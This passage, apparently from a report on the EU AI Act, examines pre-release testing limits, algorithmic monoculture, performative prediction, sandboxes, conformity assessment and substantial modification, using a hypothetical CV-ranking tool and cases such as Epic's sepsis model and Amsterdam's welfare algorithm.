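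The provider of the CV-ranking tool faces a similar choice between putting forward poor applicants and rejecting good ones. The employer notices the poor applicants and may complain, but it never meets the good ones the tool rejected. A provider that sets its thresholds using customer feedback will therefore tend to tolerate too many wrongful rejections.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the provider runs 3,000 tests and finds no harm in any of them. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. By the usual convention, we rule out values of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.001, so the tests rule out only rates of harm above about 1 in 1,000 uses.

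If 3,000 tests produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 harms in a million uses, though it may well be zero. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without harm. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the provider would need three million tests without harm.

The hypothetical CV-ranking tool ranks 60,000 applicants a year, so a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 60 harmed applicants a year. Spread over 200 employers, those cases would average about one per employer every three years, too few for any single employer to see a pattern.

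The upper limit is higher for smaller groups. If a tenth of the test applicants belong to the minority, as in real use, the provider has 300 clean tests for them. The upper limit for the minority is 1%, or 60 of the 6,000 minority applicants a year. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, such as minority women over 50, the provider has 30 tests and the limit is about 10%. The provider can test extra applicants from small groups, but the number of groups grows quickly when sex, age and ethnicity are combined.

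Both assumptions behind the rule are optimistic. Three thousand CVs made by altering 100 originals are not independent, and CVs from Dutch software firms are a poor guide to hiring in Portuguese hotels. A tester must also be able to recognise harm in individual cases, which is difficult because an unfairly low ranking usually looks like any other low ranking.

### From test results to results in use

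Epic, a supplier of health records software, sold American hospitals a model that became a well-known example of disappointing results in use. The model warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outsiders had checked it thoroughly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues examined the model at the University of Michigan's hospital.

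The researchers analysed 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. It did so 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% reported in Epic's documentation and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

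Epic has since revised the model, so these figures apply only to the earlier version. They also support better testing, because the researchers found the weakness in another hospital's records, and Epic could have done the same before selling the model there.

Hiring offers a more recent and less clear-cut comparison. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that had applicants play online games. For each position, its software recommended applicants based on how their play compared with that of at least 50 current employees.

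The vendor tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by the vendor had inspected seven of the models and found that training included constraints against unequal selection rates. The pooled results also looked acceptable. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Under American guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant.

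The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately. About 11% of the positions with enough data fell below the American standard for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

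The study does not compare each model's test results with its later performance, so we cannot tell how much of the disparity appeared only in use. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Still, the study shows that a vendor's average across customers can look fair while the results for many individual positions do not. The same could happen across the 200 employers that use the CV-ranking tool, and a provider that tested only the average would miss it.

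### Many employers, one ranking

A hiring tool that treats every group equally at every employer can still cause harm if many employers use it. Suppose ten employers each reject 80% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, all ten reject about 11% of applicants (0.8¹⁰). If they use the same ranking and cut-off, all ten reject the same 80%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so testing the tool at one employer would not reveal the difference.

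Researchers call this reliance on a shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan made the term precise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) and showed that a shared algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions, even without an unexpected shock. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) applied the idea to people whom every employer rejects, and proposed that sharing components such as training data or models makes such rejection more likely.

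Real employers' decisions fall between independence and a single shared ranking. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of about 42% would leave roughly 3% of the four-position group without a recommendation, though this simple estimate ignores differences between positions. The researchers' own baseline, which accounts for those differences, was also well below the observed rates.

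The researchers then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. The least successful applicant passed 52. Because people don't apply for every job, they also simulated applications only to positions linked by shared applicants. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Some of this correlation may be justified. A person who lacks the skills for one job often lacks them for similar jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predicted performance at work. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. They found that the rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had made the applications about equally attractive to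 each employer. Real applicants differ more, so we would expect their results to be more correlated even without a shared vendor.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people go without work whichever algorithms employers use. Suppose 1,000 people apply to ten employers that each shortlist 200 and hire 20. If the employers rank applicants identically, they all shortlist the same 200 people. If they rank them independently, about 890 people reach at least one shortlist. Either way, 200 people get jobs, because an employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list.

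The objection is right about the total, so the 80% figure is not an unemployment rate. But it is less reassuring for people at the bottom of the shared ranking. If the tool undervalues them for a bad reason, the same error hurts them repeatedly, whereas different tools might have made different errors. Hedden and Raghavan reply that it is far from clear which arrangement is more likely to exclude a particular social group, and that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm.

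That last point matters for Article 9 because the provider of a shared tool is well placed to check for this harm before release. It could rank a set of test CVs for 50 imaginary employers and count the people rejected by all of them. Given the published research, the provider could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. It could also reduce the risk, for example by adding some randomness near the cut-off or by using different models for different employers. Either change might make some rankings less accurate, so the provider would probably argue about which measures are reasonable.

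### Predictions that change what they predict

Every test described so far assumes that the system does not change what it measures. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

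In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model that makes the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They define performative risk as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a person's characteristics and outcome, ℓ for the size of the model's error in that case, and E for the average. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using the model with settings θ. Because θ appears in both the error and the distribution, changing the model also changes the data on which we should judge it.

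Performative risk is a model's error on the distribution of data that results from its own use. A fixed test set comes from a different distribution, usually the one that existed before release. It can show how well the model would have predicted the past, but adding more data from the same source does not help estimate performative risk. To estimate performative risk, a provider must put the model to use, learn from earlier releases of similar models, or make assumptions about how people will respond.

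A version of the paper's coin example, with made-up numbers, illustrates this. A coin lands heads 70% of the time when nobody makes a forecast, so a model trained on past tosses predicts 70%. But a forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads by a tenth of the amount above 50%, so the coin lands heads 72% of the time once the model is in use. Retraining raises the forecast to 72%, which raises the chance of heads again. With repeated retraining, both settle at about 72.2%.

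At that point the model is stable, meaning that further retraining would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point if the error function is well behaved and the data do not shift too much when the model changes. If those conditions fail, retraining may never reach a stable point.

A stable model may not be a good one. In the example, a forecast of 75% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. A lender could likewise reduce its prediction errors by pushing risky borrowers towards default, so even a perfect estimate of performative risk would leave some harm uncounted.

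Performative effects, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts, are more common in some tasks than in others. A scan that detects an existing tumour does not cause the tumour, and an old test set can work well for such a scan if the patients are similar. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore goes too far in holding that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Predictions about future behaviour are more prone to them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to get a better credit score, until the score no longer works.

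Applicants may learn which phrases the CV-ranking tool scores highly and copy them. The provider also finds out how well applicants perform only if an employer hires them. If the tool wrongly rejects people with career breaks, the next training set will contain few successful employees with career breaks, and the rejections will appear to have been correct.

Article 15(4) deals with part of this problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

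Limiting the rule to systems that continue to learn is hard to justify. If the CV-ranking tool updates itself every night, the rule plainly applies. If the provider freezes the software and releases a retrained version each January, it can argue that the system does not learn after release, even though the same biased data feed back into it once a year. A police forecasting tool that nobody retrains may still take in the extra offences recorded by the patrols it directs. The general duty in Article 15 to make systems resilient to errors arising from their interaction with people may cover some of these cases, but it does not mention feedback.

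### Regulatory sandboxes

If a laboratory test cannot reproduce the conditions of use, the provider can try the system in those conditions before selling it. The Act offers two ways to do this under supervision.

An AI regulatory sandbox is a programme in which an authority lets a provider develop and test a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. Participation is voluntary. Each member state must have a sandbox, alone or with others, by August 2027, a deadline that the 2026 amendments moved from August 2026. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

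In August 2025, only Spain had a working AI regulatory sandbox and 16 countries had not announced their plans, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. Marcelin also warns that unequal funding could lead providers to choose the least demanding country.

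A sandbox can help a provider understand the rules and correct its design, but it may reveal less about harm. When a project reuses personal data collected for another purpose, the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people the data describes. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls this condition particularly challenging. The condition protects those people, but it also means that a CV-ranking tool tested on their data cannot affect who gets an interview, so the test will not show whether recruiters trust the tool too much or how its rankings alter the next round of data.

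### Trials in real-world conditions

The other way is to test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under Article 60. Since 2026 this has been open to providers of most regulated products under Annex I, Section A, as well as Annex III systems. The new Article 60a lets member states allow similar trials for products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission.

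The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* page lists the conditions for a trial. The provider must register the trial, submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, and obtain its approval. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. A trial may last up to six months, and the provider may extend it once for up to another six after notifying the authority.

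Participants in real-world testing must generally give informed consent beforehand, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out. Consent protects them but can distort the results, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Jobseekers may also not be entirely free to refuse a prospective employer.

A live trial in Amsterdam shows the value of such trials, although it took place before these rules applied. From 2021 the city worked on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, and an employee examined the applications it selected. The city checked the model for bias by characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth.

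In the first tests, Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city adjusted the weights in the training data to correct this, then piloted the model on live applications. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also biased against women, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund notes in its summary of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it.

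We don't know exactly why the bias changed. The people who applied during the pilot may have differed from earlier applicants, and the historical data reflected which cases officials had chosen to investigate. Correcting one imbalance can also create another. Still, Amsterdam had tested its model far more carefully than some other cities. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

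The pilot worked in the sense that it stopped a flawed system before wider use. But the system's mistakes harmed real applicants, and the decision to stop was up to a public body that had promised to judge the results. A company that has promised investors a launch date may interpret the same results more favorably.

A trial of the CV-ranking tool would be much smaller than its later use. Suppose five employers try it for six months. At the invented rates, they would receive 750 applicants, 75 of them from the minority. Even if the trial harmed none of those 75, the true rate of harm could still be 4% by the rule of three, or 240 of the minority's 6,000 applicants a year after full release. The trial could reveal a confusing screen, an unsuitable group of applicants or recruiters who ignore the instructions. It could not show what happens when 200 employers use the same ranking, and six months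 is too short for the tool's own decisions to enter a new training set.

Providers could go further by releasing the tool in stages, first to ten employers, then to 50, then to all 200, and comparing the results before each expansion. This would show how the tool performs at larger scale and over time while it was still fairly easy to stop. The Act does not require staged release. Article 9 requires a provider to test its system before release, but not in real-world conditions, so the company may lawfully go from 3,000 test CVs to 60,000 applicants a year.

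## Assessing conformity, and reassessing after a change

Having judged the remaining risk acceptable, the provider of the CV-ranking tool must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This conformity assessment has to come before the first sale. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
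|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (employment, education, credit and others) | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Section A (lifts, toys, medical devices and others) | Whoever product law prescribes, often a notified body |

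If a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The CV-ranking tool falls under point 4, so the company that built it assesses its conformity.

### Internal control

Annex VI of the Act describes a three-step assessment, called internal control, that the provider carries out itself. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains the steps in a guide for companies in its sandbox. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which lists 13 elements, including procedures for testing, managing data and reporting incidents. Second, it examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Third, it verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

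Much of this work is reading. AESIA advises providers to add trials and tests where a requirement calls for them and to assign the work to people who know the system. It also advises them to record each check, because the market surveillance authority can ask for the record. Annex VI does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers, and nobody outside the company needs to read the file unless an authority asks for it.

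The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which AESIA describes as an indicator of conformity rather than a test of it. In the declaration, the provider states, on its own responsibility, that the system meets the high-risk requirements. For the CV-ranking tool, the company declares that it has managed the risks, tested accuracy against its own metrics and made it possible for recruiters to oversee the rankings. It does not declare that recruiters will oversee them, or that the 200 employers will treat their applicants fairly.

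Even this limited statement is hard to support if the tool runs on another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the requirements into a list of questions for developers, which they have not yet evaluated in practice. Their example is a recruitment system that uses an outside model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The system's provider is responsible for the whole system, but the model's supplier holds part of the evidence. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between the two may help the provider obtain that evidence, but not results for tests the supplier never ran.

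### Assessment by a notified body

A notified body also examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and Annex VII lets it inspect the provider's training and testing data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. If all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity fail, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters. It then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

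After the sale, the notified body audits the provider periodically, and the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision alone.

For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment under product law. For medical devices, AESIA describes yearly audits, some unannounced visits, and a review of the certificate every five years. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid a notified body by relying on harmonised standards, it may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

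There may be too few qualified assessors. The European Union gave delays in setting up national assessment arrangements as one reason for the 2026 amendments. According to AESIA, Spain has a single notified body for medical devices under the 2017 regulation. Since 2026, each designation must also specify the types of AI that the body may assess, with separate codes for text data, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. A body that can assess a scanner may therefore not be competent to assess a chatbot, so the number of notified bodies is not enough to show whether there are sufficient assessors for each type of AI.

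Existing product assessors that have already proved their independence and competence under product law may also temporarily assess AI in products covered by that law. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for these products begin. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but does not clearly end the power. A body still waiting for designation in August 2028 could therefore face a dispute over its certificates just when manufacturers need them.

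### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such words into technical instructions. If a provider follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut that presumption with evidence. Providers can comply in another way, but they must then explain why their method is good enough.

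In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research note, one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development on 21 October. The Annex III rules start in December 2027.

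The quality management standard concerns how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow it perfectly and still have no agreed method for measuring bias. When standards are missing, the provider of the CV-ranking tool loses only the presumption of conformity, because it assesses itself in any case. The provider of a facial recognition system must also go to a notified body. The Commission can fill the gap by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself.

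### Can anyone certify an effect on rights?

A standard can specify how much weight a lift cable must hold, but it is much less clear how one could specify an acceptable effect on equal treatment. In *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in Smuha (2025), Smuha and Karen Yeung object that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or ways for people to obtain redress. They trace this to the decision to regulate AI like toys or radio equipment, although AI systems are part of larger social arrangements.

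*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that a standards body's technical committee makes a political choice without democratic authority if it decides how much unfairness is tolerable, but leaves the difficult choices to the companies applying the standard if it writes down only what everyone already accepts. The paper therefore favours standards that require providers to test their systems and publish the results, so that people with the legal authority to do so can judge those results.

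A certificate cannot contain that judgement. Suppose the CV-ranking tool shortlists 20% of majority applicants and 12% of minority applicants, mainly because it rewards fluent written Dutch. Under EU equality law, a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An employer hiring people to answer customers' letters might be able to justify the gap, but one hiring warehouse staff probably could not. Using the same software, with the same test result, may be lawful for one customer and unlawful for another, so the provider cannot settle the question for both before it sells the tool.

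Defenders of standards can accept all of this, because on their view a standard need only prescribe a procedure, such as which groups to compare, how large the samples should be and what to record. Courts then decide under equality law whether the result is acceptable. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, and Punzi and colleagues treat technical compliance as a first level, after which a system must still satisfy labour and anti-discrimination law. The 2026 amendments confirm that equality bodies and similar authorities keep their own powers. These authorities can also obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. A rejected applicant can therefore bring a discrimination claim even though the tool has a CE mark.

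This reply is correct about the law, and it answers the objection that engineers would make the final decisions about rights. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about redress. A court can judge a ranking only if someone brings a case, and rejected applicants rarely know how the tool ranked others. Until a court rules, the provider decides in practice what is acceptable.

There is also the question of whether good paperwork makes a system safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model in which it need not. A vendor chooses how open to inspection its system will be (*t*) and how much effort to spend on reducing harm (*e*). The customer then chooses how closely to monitor the system (*m*). The probability of harm is a starting risk minus the vendor's effort, and the probability that usable evidence of harm emerges is

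*p* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*),

where α and β measure how much openness and monitoring help. The vendor does the minimum on openness that buyers or regulators demand. It then spends on preventing harm only while this saves it enough in expected penalties, which depend on evidence. If changing supplier is expensive, customers gain little from finding faults, so they monitor less and the vendor makes less effort.

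In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the starting risk is 0.6 and the required openness is 0.2. The probability of harm falls only to 0.37 when switching is costly, but to 0.27 when switching is easier and to zero when strong independent audits are added. The vendor's openness is the same in all three cases. The numbers are illustrative, and a real vendor may also care about its reputation or its customers' applicants. Still, the mechanism is plausible for an employer that has rebuilt its hiring around one tool, and it explains how a company could meet every visible requirement while leaving avoidable harm in place.

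Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require outside assessment of the other Annex III systems, through all or part of the notified-body procedure, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors are available. This would probably catch careless documentation and badly chosen tests. But an outside assessor would still examine the CV-ranking tool before most recruiters had used it, and would be no better placed to observe what they do with the rankings.

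### When a change requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment applies to the system as it was when the provider assessed it, but software usually changes afterward. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current deployer will use it. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

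The concept of a substantial change comes from product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains the test in the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Roughly, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or increasing the risk. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, so a new assessment of the CV-ranking tool may involve much less work than the first.

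Providers can avoid reassessment by planning changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For other systems, the definition of substantial modification in Article 3 also excludes planned changes. This is sensible for routine maintenance, because providers might leave known faults in place if every retraining required a new declaration.

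However, the exemption gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly. A plan that says "We will improve the model from time to time" would cover almost any change. A useful plan for the CV-ranking tool would state that the company retrains it each January on the previous year's applications, and releases the new version only if accuracy and selection rates for each large group stay within set limits. The word "pre-determined" suggests a plan this specific, and Schnurr reads the exemption as ending where a change exceeds the limits in the risk assessment. The Act does not specify how much detail is enough, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

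Small changes pose a different problem because they can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the minority's selection rate is 95% of the majority's when the company first assesses the tool. Five updates each lower it by three percentage points, so it ends at 80%. If the company investigates falls of five points or more but compares each version only with the one before, it never investigates. If it compares each version with the one it first assessed, it investigates after the second update. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of updates has become substantial, but warns about the cost and recommends leaving routine updates outside the regime. Companies with an interest in frequent updates, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the series in which the paper appeared or commented on it. Leaving out routine updates is still reasonable,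 provided that companies always measure change from the assessed version.

### Is it still the same system?

Under the Act, providers and authorities must decide when an updated system has become a new one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act therefore depends on an answer to the ship of Theseus puzzle, which is whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one.

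Ferrario's example is an invented hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease begins to affect older patients in particular, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds rules to reduce unfairness by age and a new way of explaining decisions, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many doctors disagree, having noticed that the explanations have become useless to patients' families.

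Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps three things: its function, the set of standards it must meet (for accuracy, fairness, explanation and so on), and the degree to which it meets them. By this test, the hospital's system has become a new one, unless the provider planned the changes in advance and the system kept its overall level of performance. The test is helpful because the provider must state what it is comparing. But requiring the same degree of performance is stricter than the law, which allows a system to improve without becoming new. Ferrario also combines the standards into a single score, so a gain in speed could hide a loss in fairness. An authority would do better to assess each requirement separately.

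A similar question is whether two copies of a tool count as the same system. Each of the 200 employers may set different weights for experience and education in the CV-ranking tool, and a few may connect it to their own databases. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for when two such copies are the same system. If they are, the company can use evidence from one employer to support claims about another. If they aren't, a test on the standard settings provides little evidence about the copy used by an employer that has set the weight for foreign degrees close to zero. The company could avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting the settings to a range it has tested.

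Sometimes a system's performance changes although nobody has touched it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthesia and to decide when to alert the ward. The supplier of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients under a plan declared in advance, so the change is not a substantial modification. Yet the other systems now receive scores from a different distribution than the one their makers tested, and the ward alarm may miss patients who are getting worse. Each supplier has followed the rules, but the Act does not clearly identify who would have to reassess the combination.

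### Who becomes the provider

Several companies may work on a system after its release, and Article 25 sets out which of them is responsible for it. According to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, which reproduces the provision, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

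The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since 2026, this help expressly includes supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing where relevant. Refusing to help can lead to a fine.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, cites Article 25 in opposing the Commission's plan to treat some broadly marketed systems as high-risk from the start. It argues that the Act already moves responsibility to whoever changes a system or its purpose. This describes the article fairly, but the transfer achieves little if whoever makes the change doesn't realise they have become the provider. Schnurr also points out that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

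Here is how four changes to the CV-ranking tool would probably turn out:

| Change | Provider afterwards | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model | The company | Only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| The company switches to a new language model | The company | Probably, unless it planned and assessed the switch |
| The company sells the tool in a new country | The company | Yes if this changes the assessed purpose; otherwise probably not |
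| An employer uses the tool for dismissals | Probably the employer | Probably |

If the company retrains the model according to its January plan and the results stay within the limits, it can release the new version without reassessment. Some employers may retrain the model themselves. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department retrains a similar tool on its last 12 months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the shift affects compliance and the original assessment did not allow for it, the employer becomes the provider. It must then complete the whole internal control procedure, including the quality management system, for software that it did not write. A company should therefore assess what a retraining button can do before offering it to customers.

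Replacing the language model that reads the CVs can change almost every ranking, even if the screens look the same. The company remains the provider of the tool, and it needs a new assessment if the replacement affects compliance, unless it planned and assessed the change in advance. Doing so is difficult when the new model does not exist yet, but the company could specify the tests that any replacement must pass.

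The model's supplier may also update it remotely. Article 25 is more naturally read as leaving the company responsible for the components it chose. Read literally, it might make the supplier the provider of the CV-ranking tool, since the supplier has modified a high-risk system, but this would be a strange result for a supplier with thousands of customers whose products it has never seen. The company should use a fixed version of the model where possible, and its contract should require notice before any update.

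Suppose the company tested the tool on Dutch CVs and now sells it, unchanged, to hotels in Portugal. Whether it needs a new assessment depends on how it originally described the tool's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. If it assessed the tool for employers in the Netherlands, offering it in Portugal changes the purpose, and the company should reassess it. If it described the purpose as ranking applicants "for employers in the EU", the purpose hasn't changed, and the company can sell the tool in Portugal without a new assessment, even though it may rank applicants with Portuguese qualifications incorrectly.

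Schnurr is uncertain about a similar case, in which a retailer extends a tool from entry-level shop jobs to all its vacancies. Moving from one use listed in Annex III to another looks substantial, but it is unclear how far a tool can expand within a single listed use before the change becomes substantial. A vague purpose should not fully protect the company, since its first assessment had to cover everything it claimed. If it promised a tool for the whole EU and tested only Dutch CVs, the original declaration was already poorly supported.

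Annex III lists recruitment and dismissal in separate points. In Schnurr's closest example, an employer starts using a recruitment tool for promotions and feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which would probably be a substantial modification. An employer that adapts the CV-ranking tool in the same way to select staff for dismissal would probably become the provider and have to assess it for that purpose. If the tool's vendor sells a dismissal feature, the vendor remains the provider and must carry out the new assessment.

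But an employer could upload its employees' old CVs, rank them and dismiss the ten at the bottom without adapting the tool. Article 3 requires "a change to an AI system", and the system has not changed. The separate rule on changed purposes does not apply either, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. On a strict reading, the employer does not become a provider and nobody has to reassess the tool. A court would probably reject this result, since it would make repurposing a high-risk system easier than repurposing a harmless one. The Commission should rule it out in its guidelines. In the meantime, the company can help by stating in its instructions that the tool is not for dismissals.

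All four cases assume that there is a first assessment to compare against, which general-purpose assistants usually lack. Schnurr describes personnel staff who rank candidates by hand, then start asking an AI office assistant to summarise CVs, and later to compare candidates' skills. No manager decides to buy a recruitment system. If the threshold for a change of purpose is low, many ordinary employers will become providers without noticing. A high threshold means the assistant can gradually take over the selection without anyone assessing it.

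### Systems already on the market

Many systems may avoid the initial assessment because Article 111(2) exempts those already on the market until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers all operators, including both providers and deployers. The prohibitions in Article 5 still apply.

If the company lawfully sells one copy of the CV-ranking tool in November 2027, just before the Annex III rules start, it can sell identical copies to the other 199 employers over the following years without assessing any of them under the Act. A competitor that launches the same kind of tool in January 2028 must first meet every requirement. The European Union justified the arrangement by saying that it gives providers enough time and clarifies the position of existing products. It also spares deployers from replacing working software immediately.

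Yet the exemption discourages repairs. If the company discovers that the tool undervalues foreign degrees, redesigning the scoring to correct this may bring the tool under the Act, while leaving the fault alone keeps it exempt. Equality and data protection law still give the company and its customers reasons to address the fault.

It is also unclear what counts as a significant change in design. According to recital 177 of the 2024 text, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". But whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and an older system never had one. A company that has retrained its tool every January will presumably argue that another retraining leaves the design unchanged. An authority could reply that the new model ranks people differently.

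Recital 177 refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose", while Article 111(2) and the 2026 recitals refer only to design. If an employer starts using an older recruitment tool for dismissals, the tool stays outside the Act under the wording of the article, though a court might use the recital to bring it in. Under either wording, the tool stays outside the Act when it gains new customers, new groups of applicants or less careful recruiters, because these change neither its design nor the provider's stated purpose.

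Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 in any case. This would include an older tool that the company sells to city councils for hiring staff. The deadline depends on whom the system is intended for, so it is less certain whether it applies if the company markets the tool only to private businesses and a council buys it anyway. Copies for private employers have no final deadline.

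## Assessing risks where the system is used

After the provider signs the declaration of conformity, the CV-ranking tool goes to 200 employers with different applicants, recruiters and habits. As deployers, these employers also have duties under the Act. Most are in Articles 26 and 27, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For Annex III systems, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

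### The duties of every deployer

Article 26 applies to all deployers of high-risk systems, whatever their size. Its main duties would look like this for an employer using the CV-ranking tool:

| Duty | What the employer does |
|---|---|
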